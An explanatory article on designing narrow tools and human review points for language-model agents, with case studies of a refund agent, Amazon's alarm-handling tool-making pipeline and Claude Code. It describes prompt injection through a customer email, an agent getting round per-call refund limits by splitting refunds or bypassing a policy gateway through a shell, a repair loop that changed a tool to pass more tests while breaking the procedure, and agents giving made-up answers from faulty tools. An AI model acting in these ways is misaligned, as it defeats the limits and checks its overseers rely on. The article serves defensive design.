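# Narrow tools and human review for language-model agents

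## Narrow tools, open computer control and where a person reviews

In work on language models, an agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and manage servers. A model by itself only produces text, so an agent acts on the outside world through whatever its developers have connected to it.

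Open computer control gives an agent a shell, or a screen, mouse and keyboard, with few limits on their use. A shell is a text interface, the best known being bash, through which the agent can run almost any command. The alternative is a small set of narrow tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call. A narrow tool does one job, accepts limited arguments and has only the authority that job needs. People decide what these tools may do, but often a model writes the code and a person reviews it.

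Narrow tools follow least privilege, a security principle older than language models, under which a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as well established and the kind of actor it applies to as new. A conventional service account runs a stable program against known resources, whereas an agent turns a request in ordinary language into a series of operations that nobody specified in advance, and it takes in untrusted text along the way. This makes least privilege more valuable but harder to apply, because the people who set the permissions don't know exactly what the task will require.

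### The tool-call loop

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model writes the call and its arguments. In the early pattern, which the paper traces to Toolformer, the model wrote the call within its prose. For example, it would begin a sentence with "It is" and then write a call to a weather function. A server ran the function and replaced the call with "sunny". Current systems separate the call from the prose but follow much the same order.

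For example, a shop might use an agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that a 32-dollar kettle, order 4471, arrived cracked. The shop has given the agent a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount, and the tool's code rejects any amount above 50 dollars.

1. The shop's program sends the model the complaint together with the tool catalog, the fixed set of tools the agent may call. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types in a form that a program can check.
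2. The model replies with a tool call, a request to run one named tool with stated arguments: the refund tool, order 4471, 32 dollars. At this point no money has moved.
3. A program outside the model checks the request. It looks for a tool of that name, for both arguments, and for a number where the amount should be. The tool's own code then compares the amount with 50.
4. If the call passes, the tool's code sends the refund to the payment service.
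5. The result, or an error message, goes back into the conversation. The model reads it and either makes another call or writes its answer to the customer.

These steps follow Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The model gets the tool's schema and result but never its source code, so a payment key in that code stays out of the text the model reads. Surapani and colleagues draw the general rule that a model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, and another part of the system has to decide whether to authorize it.

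Calls that control a shell or desktop go through the same loop as calls to narrower tools. Anthropic publishes ready-made schemas for running shell commands and for controlling a desktop or a browser, and the developer's program executes those calls as it would execute a refund. The company also trains its models on these schemas, and reports that Claude calls them more reliably than a custom tool for the same job. Because the loop is the same for both kinds of tool, how narrow an agent is depends on how much a single call can do.

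Developers once built most tools into the application that used them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it has since become an open specification. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. The agent's side requests the list of tools, receives their names, descriptions and schemas, and sends its calls in a fixed format. By July 2026, the main software libraries for MCP were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all from the sixteen months to February 2026.

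The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate every input, control access and limit the rate of calls. It recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call. The standard defines the format of the exchange, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that it does not establish whether a tool is safe, whether it has only the privileges it needs, whether its server can be trusted or whether the call achieved what the user wanted.

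### One refund, three ways

The shop's refund tool is typed, which means its arguments have declared names and types, so a program can check a call before running it. The agent can still pass another customer's order number, refund 45 dollars for a 32-dollar kettle, or refund a kettle that the customer dropped. These calls are all well-formed, so a schema check would not catch them. But the most harm one call can do is send 50 dollars to the wrong person. A reviewer sees only an order number and a sum, and can compare them with the order and the complaint in a few seconds. The shop could narrow the tool further by removing the amount argument and having the code look up the price paid. This would prevent the agent from refunding more than the price, but it would also rule out partial refunds.

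The limit applies to each call, so ten calls can send out 500 dollars. The loop makes this more likely because Model Context Protocol treats an out-of-range value as an error that should go back to the model with an explanation, so that the model can correct itself and retry. After an 80-dollar refund is rejected, the model may try refunds of 50 and 30 dollars instead. Code that counts earlier refunds on an order toward the limit would prevent this, but the wider problem is unsolved. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on the combined effect of permitted calls as one of the main gaps in current systems.

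If the same agent has a shell on a machine that stores the key to the shop's payment account, the model can write a command that sends a refund request straight to the payment service. The 50-dollar limit no longer applies, because it is in the code of a tool that the command doesn't use. If the service expects cents and the model writes dollars, the customer gets 32 cents. If the service expects dollars and the model writes cents, the command requests 3,200 dollars, and only the payment service's own checks could stop it. A script meant for one order may process every order in the table. The agent can also do things unrelated to the refund, such as deleting files, changing prices or printing the key into a log.

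A person reviewing a shell command sees its text, which may be enough for a one-line request. But if the command starts a script, the reviewer sees only the script's name, and the effect depends on files and settings that the command doesn't show.

When the agent works by mouse and keyboard, it receives a picture of the shop's admin page and replies with clicks and keystrokes. Zhu and Cai point out that the meaning of a click depends on the window's layout, timing, which field has the focus, and application state that the picture may not show. The agent may click the refund button one row too low, or type 32 into a field that already holds a zero. If the page is slow, it may click twice and perhaps refund twice. It can also go to any other page that the account can open, including the one for bank details. A reviewer gets a screenshot and a pair of coordinates, and has to work out which button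 lies under them. The method's one large advantage is that it works with old or closed software that offers no other way in. If the admin page has its own cap on refunds, that cap still applies.

Suppose the shop had instead put its limit in the prompt, telling the agent never to refund more than 50 dollars. The model would read that instruction as text alongside the customer's email, and the customer could write that head office has raised the limit for damaged goods. This is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a post on tool safety that this works because models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. With the limit in the prompt, the outcome depends on how the model weighs the two pieces of text,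 whereas code would compare the refund amount with 50 regardless of the email.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells this kind of check as a product. Its gateway sits between an agent and its tools, blocks all calls by default and allows only those that match a written policy. AWS says that the check runs outside the agent's own code, so it works the same way however developers build the agent, and that people can audit it separately from the application. The guarantee covers only calls that pass through the gateway. An agent that also has a shell and a payment key can bypass the gateway and reach the payment service directly. For this reason, Zhu and Cai want the same policy to cover both structured calls and open control, which they would keep as a fallback for tasks that structured calls can't handle.

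Prompts are still useful for instructions that a programmer would struggle to turn into a comparison between numbers, such as "Be generous with long-standing customers."

### Three senses of "narrow"

People call a tool narrow because of its description, the arguments its code accepts, or what its credential permits. In practice, some tools are narrow in one of these ways but broad in another.

A model reads tool descriptions when it chooses a tool. A description influences what the model is likely to try, but it enforces nothing. MCP lets a server add annotations to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and many applications use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a server can annotate a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files, so applications must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. By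 default, the standard treats a tool with no annotations as potentially destructive. An earlier version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), described tools as arbitrary code execution, so a tool described as "looks up an order" can do whatever its program does.

A tool's schema and code determine which arguments it accepts. A tool can declare types for its arguments and still be very broad. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a database tool that takes a region and a query, both as text. The schema allows any query, including one that empties a table, although the server's code or the database may refuse it. The refund tool accepts a narrow range of arguments because its code rejects most of the numbers that its schema allows.

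The credential is the key or token with which the tool's code acts on another system. It can limit what a tool does even when the tool's arguments allow many operations, as at the online payments company Stripe. Stripe's documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, lists the tools on the company's server. One of them can create, change or delete data across much of Stripe's system, including creating a refund, canceling a subscription or deleting a coupon. Stripe combines these operations because a separate tool for each would give the model too much text to read. An account holder can issue a key for agents with only the permissions the agent needs, and from December 2026 the server rejects full-access keys.

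Permissions on a key are fairly coarse. Stripe's *API permissions reference* sorts them by type of record and by reading or writing, so one permission covers creating, sending and voiding an invoice. Surapani and colleagues find that the delegated tokens used by many online services are similarly coarse, so a permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the topic. A limit on amounts therefore has to be set elsewhere. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes how an administrator can write a rule that blocks refunds above a threshold, or holds them for a second person, whatever tool or key the request came through.

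The shop's refund tool may be the reverse case. Its description and arguments are narrow, but a hurried developer might give its code a full-access key. This does no harm while the code is sound, but a flaw in the code or a stolen key would expose the whole payment account. A shell on a machine with no payment key and no network accepts broad arguments but gives no access to money. Of the three senses, the credential matters most for the worst case because it limits the damage even when the model and the tool's code both fail, while the accepted arguments limit everyday mistakes.

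### Where a person can review

A person can look at the tool's specification, at its code, at the agent's plan, at each action or at the finished result.

A tool's specification consists of its name, description and schema. It takes a minute or two to read, and anyone who knows the business can judge whether a refund tool should exist and what it should accept. The specification shows what its author intended, or wants others to believe, but not what the code does. Specifications also change. An MCP server may alter its list of tools after a person has approved it, and the standard provides a notification for this. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever a tool's schema changes or an agent gains a tool.

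Code review, in which a person reads a tool's source before it enters use, takes the most skill and time per reading. The shop does it once for each version, and that reading covers every later call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a probably accidental example of an error that code review can catch. AWS customers write their gateway policies in Cedar. The example's requirement, written in English, is that only John may process refunds, and only of 500 dollars or less. The policy printed beneath it allows a refund only when the amount is less than 500 dollars. It therefore blocks a refund of exactly 500 dollars, which the requirement allows, and a reviewer couldn't find this error by reading the requirement alone.

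Code review can't show which key the shop will install with the tool or what the agent will ask the tool to do. When the tool runs on another company's server, the reviewer may not have the source, or may be unable to confirm that the server runs the published version. Tests help, but Zhu and Cai caution that they capture only part of the intended behavior, and that a plausible change can introduce a security problem outside the tested path.

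In plan approval, a person accepts or rejects the agent's proposed course of action before it starts. For the kettle, the plan might be to look up the order, refund the price and write to the customer. The person only has to read one short plan per task, and can catch an agent that has misunderstood the job. But they approve the plan before the agent runs into problems such as an order with two kettles on it or an email with hidden instructions. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a refund agent that works from a plan, built with software from the company Portia AI. Its developers also used ordinary code that always halts the agent before the refund and asks a person, who is given an assessment written by a model.

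That halt is action approval, in which a person accepts or rejects a single tool call before it runs. The person sees the real arguments at the last point where refusing leaves nothing to undo. Reviewing every call takes time, though. At half a minute each, 400 refunds a day take more than three hours, and reviewers tire. Rules can reduce the number of calls that need review. Stripe, for example, can be set to hold a refund for review only if it exceeds a set amount or if requests have come too fast. The second condition partly guards against someone avoiding the amount limit by making many small refunds. Refunds requested with an agent's key need approval by default, though an administrator can delete that rule. Nobody can approve their own request, and a request that gets no answer expires after 14 days.

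An approver still does not know whether the kettle was cracked, and cannot tell from a single call how it will combine with the next one. Zhu and Cai add that approval prompts may be too technical or may arrive after the decision that mattered, and that people tend to approve recommendations that the agent presents confidently. The model-written assessment in the Portia example could encourage such approval, particularly if the model that wrote it had read the same misleading email.

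The last opportunity for review is after the agent has finished. The reviewer should check whether the payment record shows a refund of 32 dollars for order 4471, and give less weight to the agent's own account of what it did. τ-bench, which tests agents on retail and airline customer service, likewise scores the final state of the database. Checking results takes little work because a shop can sample them, but a few correct results are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent gets 98 refunds in 100 right and its errors are independent, the chance that fifty in a row are right is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The check also comes after the money has been sent, and it covers only the records that someone thought to inspect. A reviewer who looked only at the payment record would not notice if the agent issued the correct refund but also sent the customer list to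 a stranger.

The value of the two earliest reviews depends on the tool. A person who has read the code of the refund tool knows the limits of every later call to it. Reading a shell tool's code reveals almost nothing about what later calls will do, because the model writes the command just before each call and passes it as an argument. The reviewer then has to read that command during action approval, when there is the least time to do so.

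## Models that write tools: Amazon's loading-dock alarm system

Someone can review a narrow tool's code once instead of checking every call to it, but somebody has to write the code first. A business may need dozens of these tools and has to revise them whenever the systems they query change. In tool-making, a language model writes the code of a tool that its owners will keep and reuse. Amazon uses tool-making in its warehouses, where a model turned a written procedure for handling alarms into 44 small tools.

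Programs that extend their own abilities are older than language models. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and threw out rules that had stopped being useful. The first tool-making systems built on language models tried to work without a person in this role.

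### Tests in place of a reviewer

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, first circulated in 2023, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the work between an expensive model and a cheap one. The expensive model, OpenAI's GPT-4, reads three solved examples of a task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and writes a general Python function for it. It then turns three more examples into unit tests, which check the function's output against known answers. If the function passes, GPT-3.5 Turbo receives it with examples of how to call it. GPT-3.5 Turbo costs less than a fifteenth as much as GPT-4 and only has to turn each new question into a function call. A third model decides whether an existing tool fits a new request, and was right about 95% of the time.

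Given only a few solved examples, GPT-3.5 got 18.9% of the meeting problems right. With the tool, it solved all of them. On most of the six tasks, GPT-3.5 did about as well with GPT-4's tools as GPT-4 did. The check on the tools was weak, though. When a test failed, GPT-4 could correct how the test called the function but not the function itself. In 60 trials, error messages helped GPT-4 fix a mistake only twice. When GPT-3.5 made the tools instead, it failed in all five attempts on three of the six tasks. On the hard tasks, it failed mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they had not solved the problem of validating such tools for real use.

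Functions that sort words or compare calendars are short enough to write from scratch. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, wanted tools for fields such as medical research, where the useful software is large and other scientists have already published it. Their system, ToolMaker, starts from a one-sentence task, the address of a code repository and one example input. It installs the software in an isolated environment, reads the repository, writes a function and runs it on the example. The system never has the right answer to compare with, so a model judges whether the output looks plausible. If it doesn't, ToolMaker looks for the cause and rewrites the function.

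To score ToolMaker on 15 tasks, the researchers wrote 124 unit tests that it couldn't see. Twelve of the 15 tools passed all their tests, at an average cost of 94 cents per tool. OpenHands, a general coding agent, made three that passed. One of ToolMaker's failures was a protein tool that couldn't handle a sequence with a masked position, because the example input had none. When the researchers added a masked position to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed. Wölflein and colleagues caution that a tool can pass the tests and still be wrong, and that experts would need to check tools for uses such as clinical research.

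Both systems used a test or a model's opinion where they might have used a human reviewer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how badly this can go. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write tools while it worked through a series of tasks. They saved the source of 222 tools and ran each one on inputs the model had never seen. For 215 of them, every answer was wrong. Nothing had flagged the faults during the work, because the automatic check scored only the answers to the tasks. Hand-written versions of the same tools passed every test, so the tests were possible to pass.

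These figures come from a small model, and two of the three tool-making methods were adaptations that lacked the reference tests the originals relied on. A stronger model with better tests should do much better, as Amazon's did. But a tool can work on the case it was written for and fail on all others, and checking it on that one case will not reveal this.

Some later designs add a reviewer, either a model or a person. In *El Agente Forjador* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds tools for quantum simulation, a second model reviews each new tool. Tools built by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score of a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, from 65.7% to 82.2% on chemistry tasks. Reusing the tools also cost 33% to 78% less than making new ones for each task. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) describes OpenTools, a shared library in which automatic scanners and tests check each submitted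 tool, but a human maintainer decides whether to accept it. Amazon's system uses tests, models and people to check its tools.

### From a written procedure to 44 tools

The outbound dock is the last stop in an Amazon warehouse, where packages are sorted and loaded for delivery. If a conveyor jams or a camera fails there, the problem can spread across the dock within minutes. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, by Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes an agent that handles the dock's alarms. The agent works out what has failed and chooses a response, which may be a simple alert or a more disruptive step such as shutting down equipment or changing staffing.

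The agent follows a standard operating procedure, a written set of instructions that Amazon has arranged as a tree of 44 decision steps and 19 actions. Some decision steps test whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. Others identify the cause of the problem, and the rest check whether the most disruptive actions are justified. Before the agent shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup, for example, it must check that the remaining capacity can handle the flow of items, or that the robot is making so many errors that leaving it on would be worse.

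*Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design in which a main agent worked through the tree and handed each step to a second agent, which wrote and ran new Python code on warehouse data until it had an answer. Each step typically took 10 to 20 model turns, and each alarm involved three to ten steps. In most of these turns, the second agent was translating a sentence of the procedure into the same query it had written for earlier alarms.

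The tool-making pipeline does this translation once, before deployment. It goes through the following stages for each of the 44 decision steps.

1. The agent that used to write fresh code runs on three past cases with known answers. The pipeline records its code, the data that came back and whether its answer was right. This record is the execution trace. It supplies details that the procedure leaves out, such as what a field is called and what type of data it holds.
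2. The tool-maker, an open-weight model called GLM-4.7, reads the text of the step, the neighboring steps and the trace. It writes a Python function that takes a warehouse, a time and some context, and returns "true", "false" or "no data".
3. The pipeline runs the function on a larger set of past cases with known answers, usually 100 to 200 of them. If the function gets any wrong, a model writes a short diagnosis and the tool-maker rewrites the function.
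4. This test-and-repair loop stops when the function passes every case, or after three rounds. The pipeline keeps the version that passed the most cases.

In production, the agent calls the tool and receives the verdict, the measured value, the threshold and a short explanation. If the tool crashes, the agent writes new code for that step and keeps using tools for the others. Amazon trained the agent with some of its tools switched off so that it would still be able to write this code. In a test with every tool disabled, one version got 96.9% of alarms right, about the same as an agent trained without tools.

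Each tool checks one thing about the state of the dock. The main agent carries out actions separately, so no tool shuts down a robot or sends workers home. A wrong verdict from a tool can still lead the agent to take a wrong action. At one warehouse, Liu and colleagues report that the agent sent 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets in response to roughly 8,000 triggers. Amazon's results are weak evidence about tools that move money or delete records themselves, because a flaw in the code of those tools does the damage directly.

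The fallback also leaves the agent with a general ability to run code, so the 44 tools limit only what it normally does. Kujanpää and colleagues do not report how often the fallback runs in production, or what credentials the tools and the newly written code use.

### What the trace and the repair loop add

The researchers tested the pipeline by removing parts of it. They counted a tool as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every one of 100 to 200 cases that the pipeline had not used. The table gives the average percentage of the 44 steps for which a single run of the pipeline produced a correct tool.

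| Parts of the pipeline in use | GLM-4.7 (deployed) | GLM-5 | Qwen3 235B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure alone | 75.7 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 56.4 |
| Procedure and trace | 84.9 | 83.4 | 71.6 | 60.4 |
| Procedure and repair loop | 89.3 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 58.7 |
| Procedure, trace and repair loop | 94.5 | 93.6 | 81.1 | 65.8 |

GLM-4.7 got about 33 of the 44 tools fully correct when it had only the procedure, and between 41 and 42 when it also had the trace and the repair loop. Amazon deployed all 44 tools, 42 of which were fully correct. It included the other two because tools that fail this strict test typically miss only one to three unusual cases out of about 200.

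The trace helps tool-makers avoid mistakes that are easy to make when reading the procedure. One step should return "true" when there are no violations, but models kept adding a condition that the count must be above zero. When the fresh code in the trace made the same mistake, the tool-maker could see that the code's answer had been graded wrong, and it left the condition out. Without the trace, tool-makers also tended to round a value before comparing it with the threshold, so 79.6 would pass as 80.

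For GLM-4.7, extra repair could not make up for a missing trace. In one experiment the model used 982,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, on repair alone and got 87.0% of the tools right. A version with both a trace and repair got 91.2% right with only 596,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, did reach 94.3% without a trace, after ten rounds of repair. Qwen3 235B had a trace but drew wrong conclusions from it about the layout of the data, and wrote some tools that crashed. The method therefore depends a good deal on the model that writes the tools. A strong model can do this offline, because the library only has to be generated once, which took about 800,000 tokens for the full library.

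### Errors and delays in handling alarms

A correct tool is useful only if the agent handles alarms better with it. Kujanpää and colleagues tested this on 1,500 past alarms for which they knew the right observations, causes and actions. With tools, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% for an agent built on the small model Qwen3 32B, and from 1.7% to 0.8% for one built on GLM-4.5-Air.

The researchers read cases where the agents with and without tools disagreed, and found two recurring faults in the fresh-code approach. Sometimes the second agent strayed from the procedure, for instance by using a similar but different measurement. Other times it reached the right conclusion but reported it wrongly to the main agent. A tool always uses the same measurement and returns its verdict in a fixed form, so neither fault can occur.

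For GLM-4.5-Air, the fall in errors probably overstates the practical gain. Most of the improvement was in what the agent observed. Its share of correct actions rose only from 99.3% to 99.4%, which could be chance. For Qwen3 32B, correct actions rose from 97.4% to 98.4%, which is unlikely to be chance. The Qwen3 result matters more because a wrong action does more harm on a loading dock than a wrong observation.

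Tools also cut the median time to handle an alarm in production by 42% on Qwen3 32B, mainly because the agent wrote far less code. Since a verdict is only a few words long, the main agent can call the tools directly instead of through a second agent. In a separate offline test on GLM-4.5-Air, that change cut the median by a further 62%. Amazon withholds the absolute times for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the 42% cut saved seconds or minutes.

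These results all come from one application, and the people who built the system also evaluated it. The setting also suits the method, because a written procedure exists, the same steps recur thousands of times, and the data sources rarely change. Kujanpää and colleagues do not claim that the approach would work for looser instructions.

### Where people come in

People are involved at five points, most of them before the agent handles an alarm. First, human experts write the procedure, though a model may help. Liu and colleagues describe a model that draws on documents and interviews with experts, organizes the information into a tree of steps, and returns cases to the expert when the agent's behavior differs from what the expert expected.

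The pipeline tests each tool against known answers, or labels, which also come from experts. The experts explained the logic of every step, and Amazon's researchers wrote a program that applied it to past data, then checked the program with the experts. The program supplied about 16,000 labels. So the researchers had to implement each step themselves before they could test a model's implementation. They couldn't simply deploy their program, because it reads complete historical records, while live data has different field names and arrives with gaps. They expect the pipeline to save engineers the most work later, in maintenance, when the data changes.

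Future tools may need fewer labels. Using Claude Opus 4.6 and only five labeled cases per step, the pipeline got 91.8% of the tools fully right. A variant without labels, in which ten candidate tools vote on the answer and other models act as judges, got 91.6%. Labels can also hide mistakes. If the experts and the researchers misunderstood a step in the same way, the tool and its tests would share the error, and the tool would still get a perfect score.

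The third point comes when a tool needs fixing. The pipeline writes a new version, and a person reviews it after it has passed the held-out cases. The fourth comes when Amazon wants to replace the agent. The new agent first runs in shadow, handling live alarms alongside the current one without its decisions taking effect. People then examine the alarms on which the two agents disagreed. This saves them from looking at thousands of alarms where nothing went wrong, but they will miss any mistake that both agents make. At the fifth point, a person rewrites steps of the procedure that turn out to be ambiguous.

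Kujanpää and colleagues do not report whether reviewers read the source code, how long a review takes, or how many tools reviewers have rejected and why. A reviewer who does read the code won't see the thresholds, because each tool looks them up for its own site when it runs. Amazon has not had to withdraw a tool version since deployment, which is a good sign, but the tests could explain that as easily as the reviewers could. The researchers also do not describe anyone approving the agent's individual actions.

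Still, tool-making makes it feasible for someone to read the code at all. Since deployment, the agent has used the tools on more than 5,000 alarms. Each alarm takes three to ten steps, so the agent has evaluated between 15,000 and 50,000 steps. Under the old design, it would have written new code for each evaluation, which comes to roughly 340 to 1,140 pieces of code to read for every tool in the library.

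If carefully reading one tool takes an hour, reading the whole library takes 44 hours, or about one working week. If the model instead wrote fresh code for the same alarms, reviewing it would take between 500 and 1,670 hours, even at two minutes per piece. Reviewers would also have to read the code while a fault was spreading across the dock, so in practice nobody would review it.

Reviewing later versions adds to the 44 hours. If Amazon replaced every tool once a month, reviewers would read 528 tools a year, which is still manageable. They would not see any code that the agent writes when it falls back. Review also helps only if reviewers notice mistakes, which is far from certain.

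### Ambiguous steps in the procedure

Four of the 44 steps caused almost all of the remaining failures. In three of them, the failures came from unusual data, such as missing values or a negative divisor in a formula. Neither the procedure nor the labeled cases covered such data. No test failed, so the repair loop had nothing to fix. When the researchers added labeled cases of this kind, the share of fully correct tools rose from 94.5% to 96.6%.

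The fourth step was unclear about which period to average some readings over. After the researchers also clarified this wording, the share reached 99.9%. They ran both experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, and Amazon has not deployed the resulting tools. Clearer wording also reduced the need for labels, as a newer Claude model reached 99.1% with the clarified procedure and no labeled cases.

The fourth step also shows how the repair loop can make a tool worse. This step decides whether a conveyor belt is empty enough for the warehouse to reduce staff, and the procedure requires the average over the five minutes up to the latest reading. The tool-maker's first version was nearly right, but it failed six tests because it left out a reading at the exact start of the five minutes. It tested for "later than" instead of "at or later than". AWS's refund policy had the same kind of error, which blocked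 a refund of exactly 500 dollars. Two rounds later, the tool-maker had replaced the five-minute average with a ten-minute one. This version failed fewer tests, so the pipeline ranked it higher, but it no longer followed the procedure.

The difference could matter on a busy dock. Suppose a belt's last three readings, taken five minutes apart, are 0%, 30% and 40% full, and staff may leave if the average is at most 25%. The correct average uses the last two readings and is 35%, so the staff stay. The first version uses only the last reading, 40%, so they also stay. The "repaired" version averages all three and gets about 23%, so the staff may leave while the belt is filling up.

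A person who compared the code with the procedure would have had a fair chance of noticing that the code used ten minutes where the procedure required five, even though the test score favored the code. This is the best argument in Amazon's results for having a person read the code even when there are plenty of tests. But the reader needs a clear procedure to compare it with, and here the procedure was part of the problem. Kujanpää and colleagues regard clarifying a procedure as inherently human work, because the procedure expresses what its author wants to happen. Liu and colleagues similarly trace the remaining errors in the wider system to gaps in the procedure and to poor data. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

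### When the data changes under a tool

Tests and code review cover a tool as it was when it entered use. Its behavior can later drift from what the reviewer approved if the data it reads changes or the owner of an outside tool alters it. Amazon logs the version, input and output of every tool call, and a monitoring agent reads the logs in batches. Because a tool gives the same output for the same input, an unexpected pattern in the logs suggests that the data has changed. When a model writes new code for each alarm, differences in the code hide such patterns. Stable tools revealed three faults in Amazon's data sources.

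The first fault was in a field that had one data type in the test environment and another in production. Freshly written code had silently adapted to whichever type it found, but the tool crashed the same way every time, which led the engineers to the cause. The second fault was in a source that reported the total number of events so far, although the procedure referred to events still in progress. The tool had passed its tests, but the monitoring agent noticed that it returned "true" suspiciously often in production. In the third, a source switched from percentages to decimals without warning, so 75 became 0.75. The monitoring agent caught this because the logged values had shifted.

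The switch to decimals was the most dangerous of these because it caused no error message. A tool that returned "true" when a conveyor was more than 60% blocked would have worked when the value was 75, but once the same blockage was recorded as 0.75, it would have returned "false" for every blockage until someone noticed. Code written fresh for each alarm might have adjusted to the new format on some alarms and not on others. A stable tool makes the same mistake every time, which does more harm at first but is much easier to detect.

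The agent that calls a tool is unlikely to catch the tool's faults reliably. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so 58.8% of the time. They also reported problems 26.8% of the time when nothing was wrong. Telling them to check every result made no difference. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with a made-up answer and no warning, because the agent had accepted bad data. Amazon's monitoring agent had an easier task, since it could compare many calls.

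Reviewers could not have found the change to decimals by reading the tool's code, because the code was still the same. Amazon can still respond quickly. The pipeline writes a new version, the version goes through the tests and a manual review, and engineers switch to it by changing a setting. If the new version is worse, they can switch back the same way.

Amazon can do this because it owns the tools. A business that uses another company's tools may not learn when they change. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated the same calls to tools on 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools began returning different results, although every server still reported the same version number. Some changes of this kind are harmless, since a tool that reports current conditions should give new answers.

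Other changes affect security. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If an agent asks for a new repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. A business that went back to version 1.3 for an unrelated reason could accidentally publish its code. One version of DBHub, a server for databases, let a call change data in what was supposed to be read-only mode, while a later version rejects the same call. Changes like these need not appear in the tool's description or schema.

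One defense is to ask for a new approval whenever a tool's definition changes, as Surapani and colleagues recommend. *SchemaCaps* (2026) finds that VS Code, a widely used code editor, instead ties a user's approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid even if the tool starts accepting a wider range of arguments. Stricter rules create more work for the user. For the updates that *SchemaCaps* examines, asking again after any change to a definition would produce 2,004 requests, 807 of them for changes to only the title or description. Asking only when the accepted arguments change would reduce the number to 1,197. Neither rule checks the values a tool returns, so neither would catch a tool that starts returning 0.75 instead of 75.

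## How people design and retire tools: Claude Code

A tool can also stop working well because the model that calls it has changed. Programmers have used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since February 2025, mostly on their own machines. Its team has revised or removed several tools as the company's models improved. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, describes several of these revisions, including some that failed.

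Claude Code includes Bash, a shell, so it is not a narrow system and its other tools do little to confine the agent. Some of those tools help the model work better, and others turn an action into something the program can recognize and show to a person.

### Three attempts at asking a question

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can ask in an ordinary reply. The team found that answering such questions took users too long, so it looked for a way to show the questions as a form with options to pick from.

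In plan mode, Claude works out an approach before it changes any code, then calls a tool that shows the plan to the user for approval. The team's first attempt added a field to this tool for a list of questions. This was the easiest change to make, but it confused Claude, because one call now contained both a plan and questions whose answers might change the plan. Suppose the plan stores customer records in one database, and Claude asks in the same call whether the user would prefer another. If the user says yes, the plan is already wrong, and it is unclear whether Claude should call the tool again. Approval would also mean less, because users would be approving a plan that their own answers had invalidated.

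In the second attempt, Claude had to write its questions as a bulleted list with the alternatives in brackets, which the program would turn into a form. Claude usually managed this, but sometimes it added sentences, left out options or abandoned the format. A program can reject a malformed tool call and request another, but this one had to guess what a stray sentence meant.

The third attempt was a separate tool called AskUserQuestion. Claude can call it at any time, though its instructions encourage this mainly in plan mode. The tool opens a dialog with multiple-choice questions and pauses the agent's loop until the user answers. Shihipar reports that Claude called the tool readily and that its questions were good, but gives no figures. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked how the team decides whether a new tool is worth adding. Shihipar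 replied that AskUserQuestion was hard to measure, partly because it is a matter of users' taste, and that the team had relied on trying it inside the company.

AskUserQuestion is a narrow tool that sends the user a question and can't change files or run commands. It halts the agent only when the model calls it, whereas in the Portia AI refund agent, ordinary code always stops before the refund. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it also changed Claude to ask only about decisions it can't make itself, according to *Compare Versions*, a copy of the release notes. Users may therefore get fewer questions after an update without changing any settings.

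On July 1, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that when a user didn't answer a question from Claude within 60 seconds, the dialog closed and the tool returned an instruction to proceed on its best judgment. According to *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, the countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, the program submitted half-finished answers, and the release notes didn't mention the change. Permission prompts and plan approvals still waited for a response. But some users had turned permission prompts off or had approved commands such as deployment in advance, and for them a question could be the last chance for a person to stop the agent.

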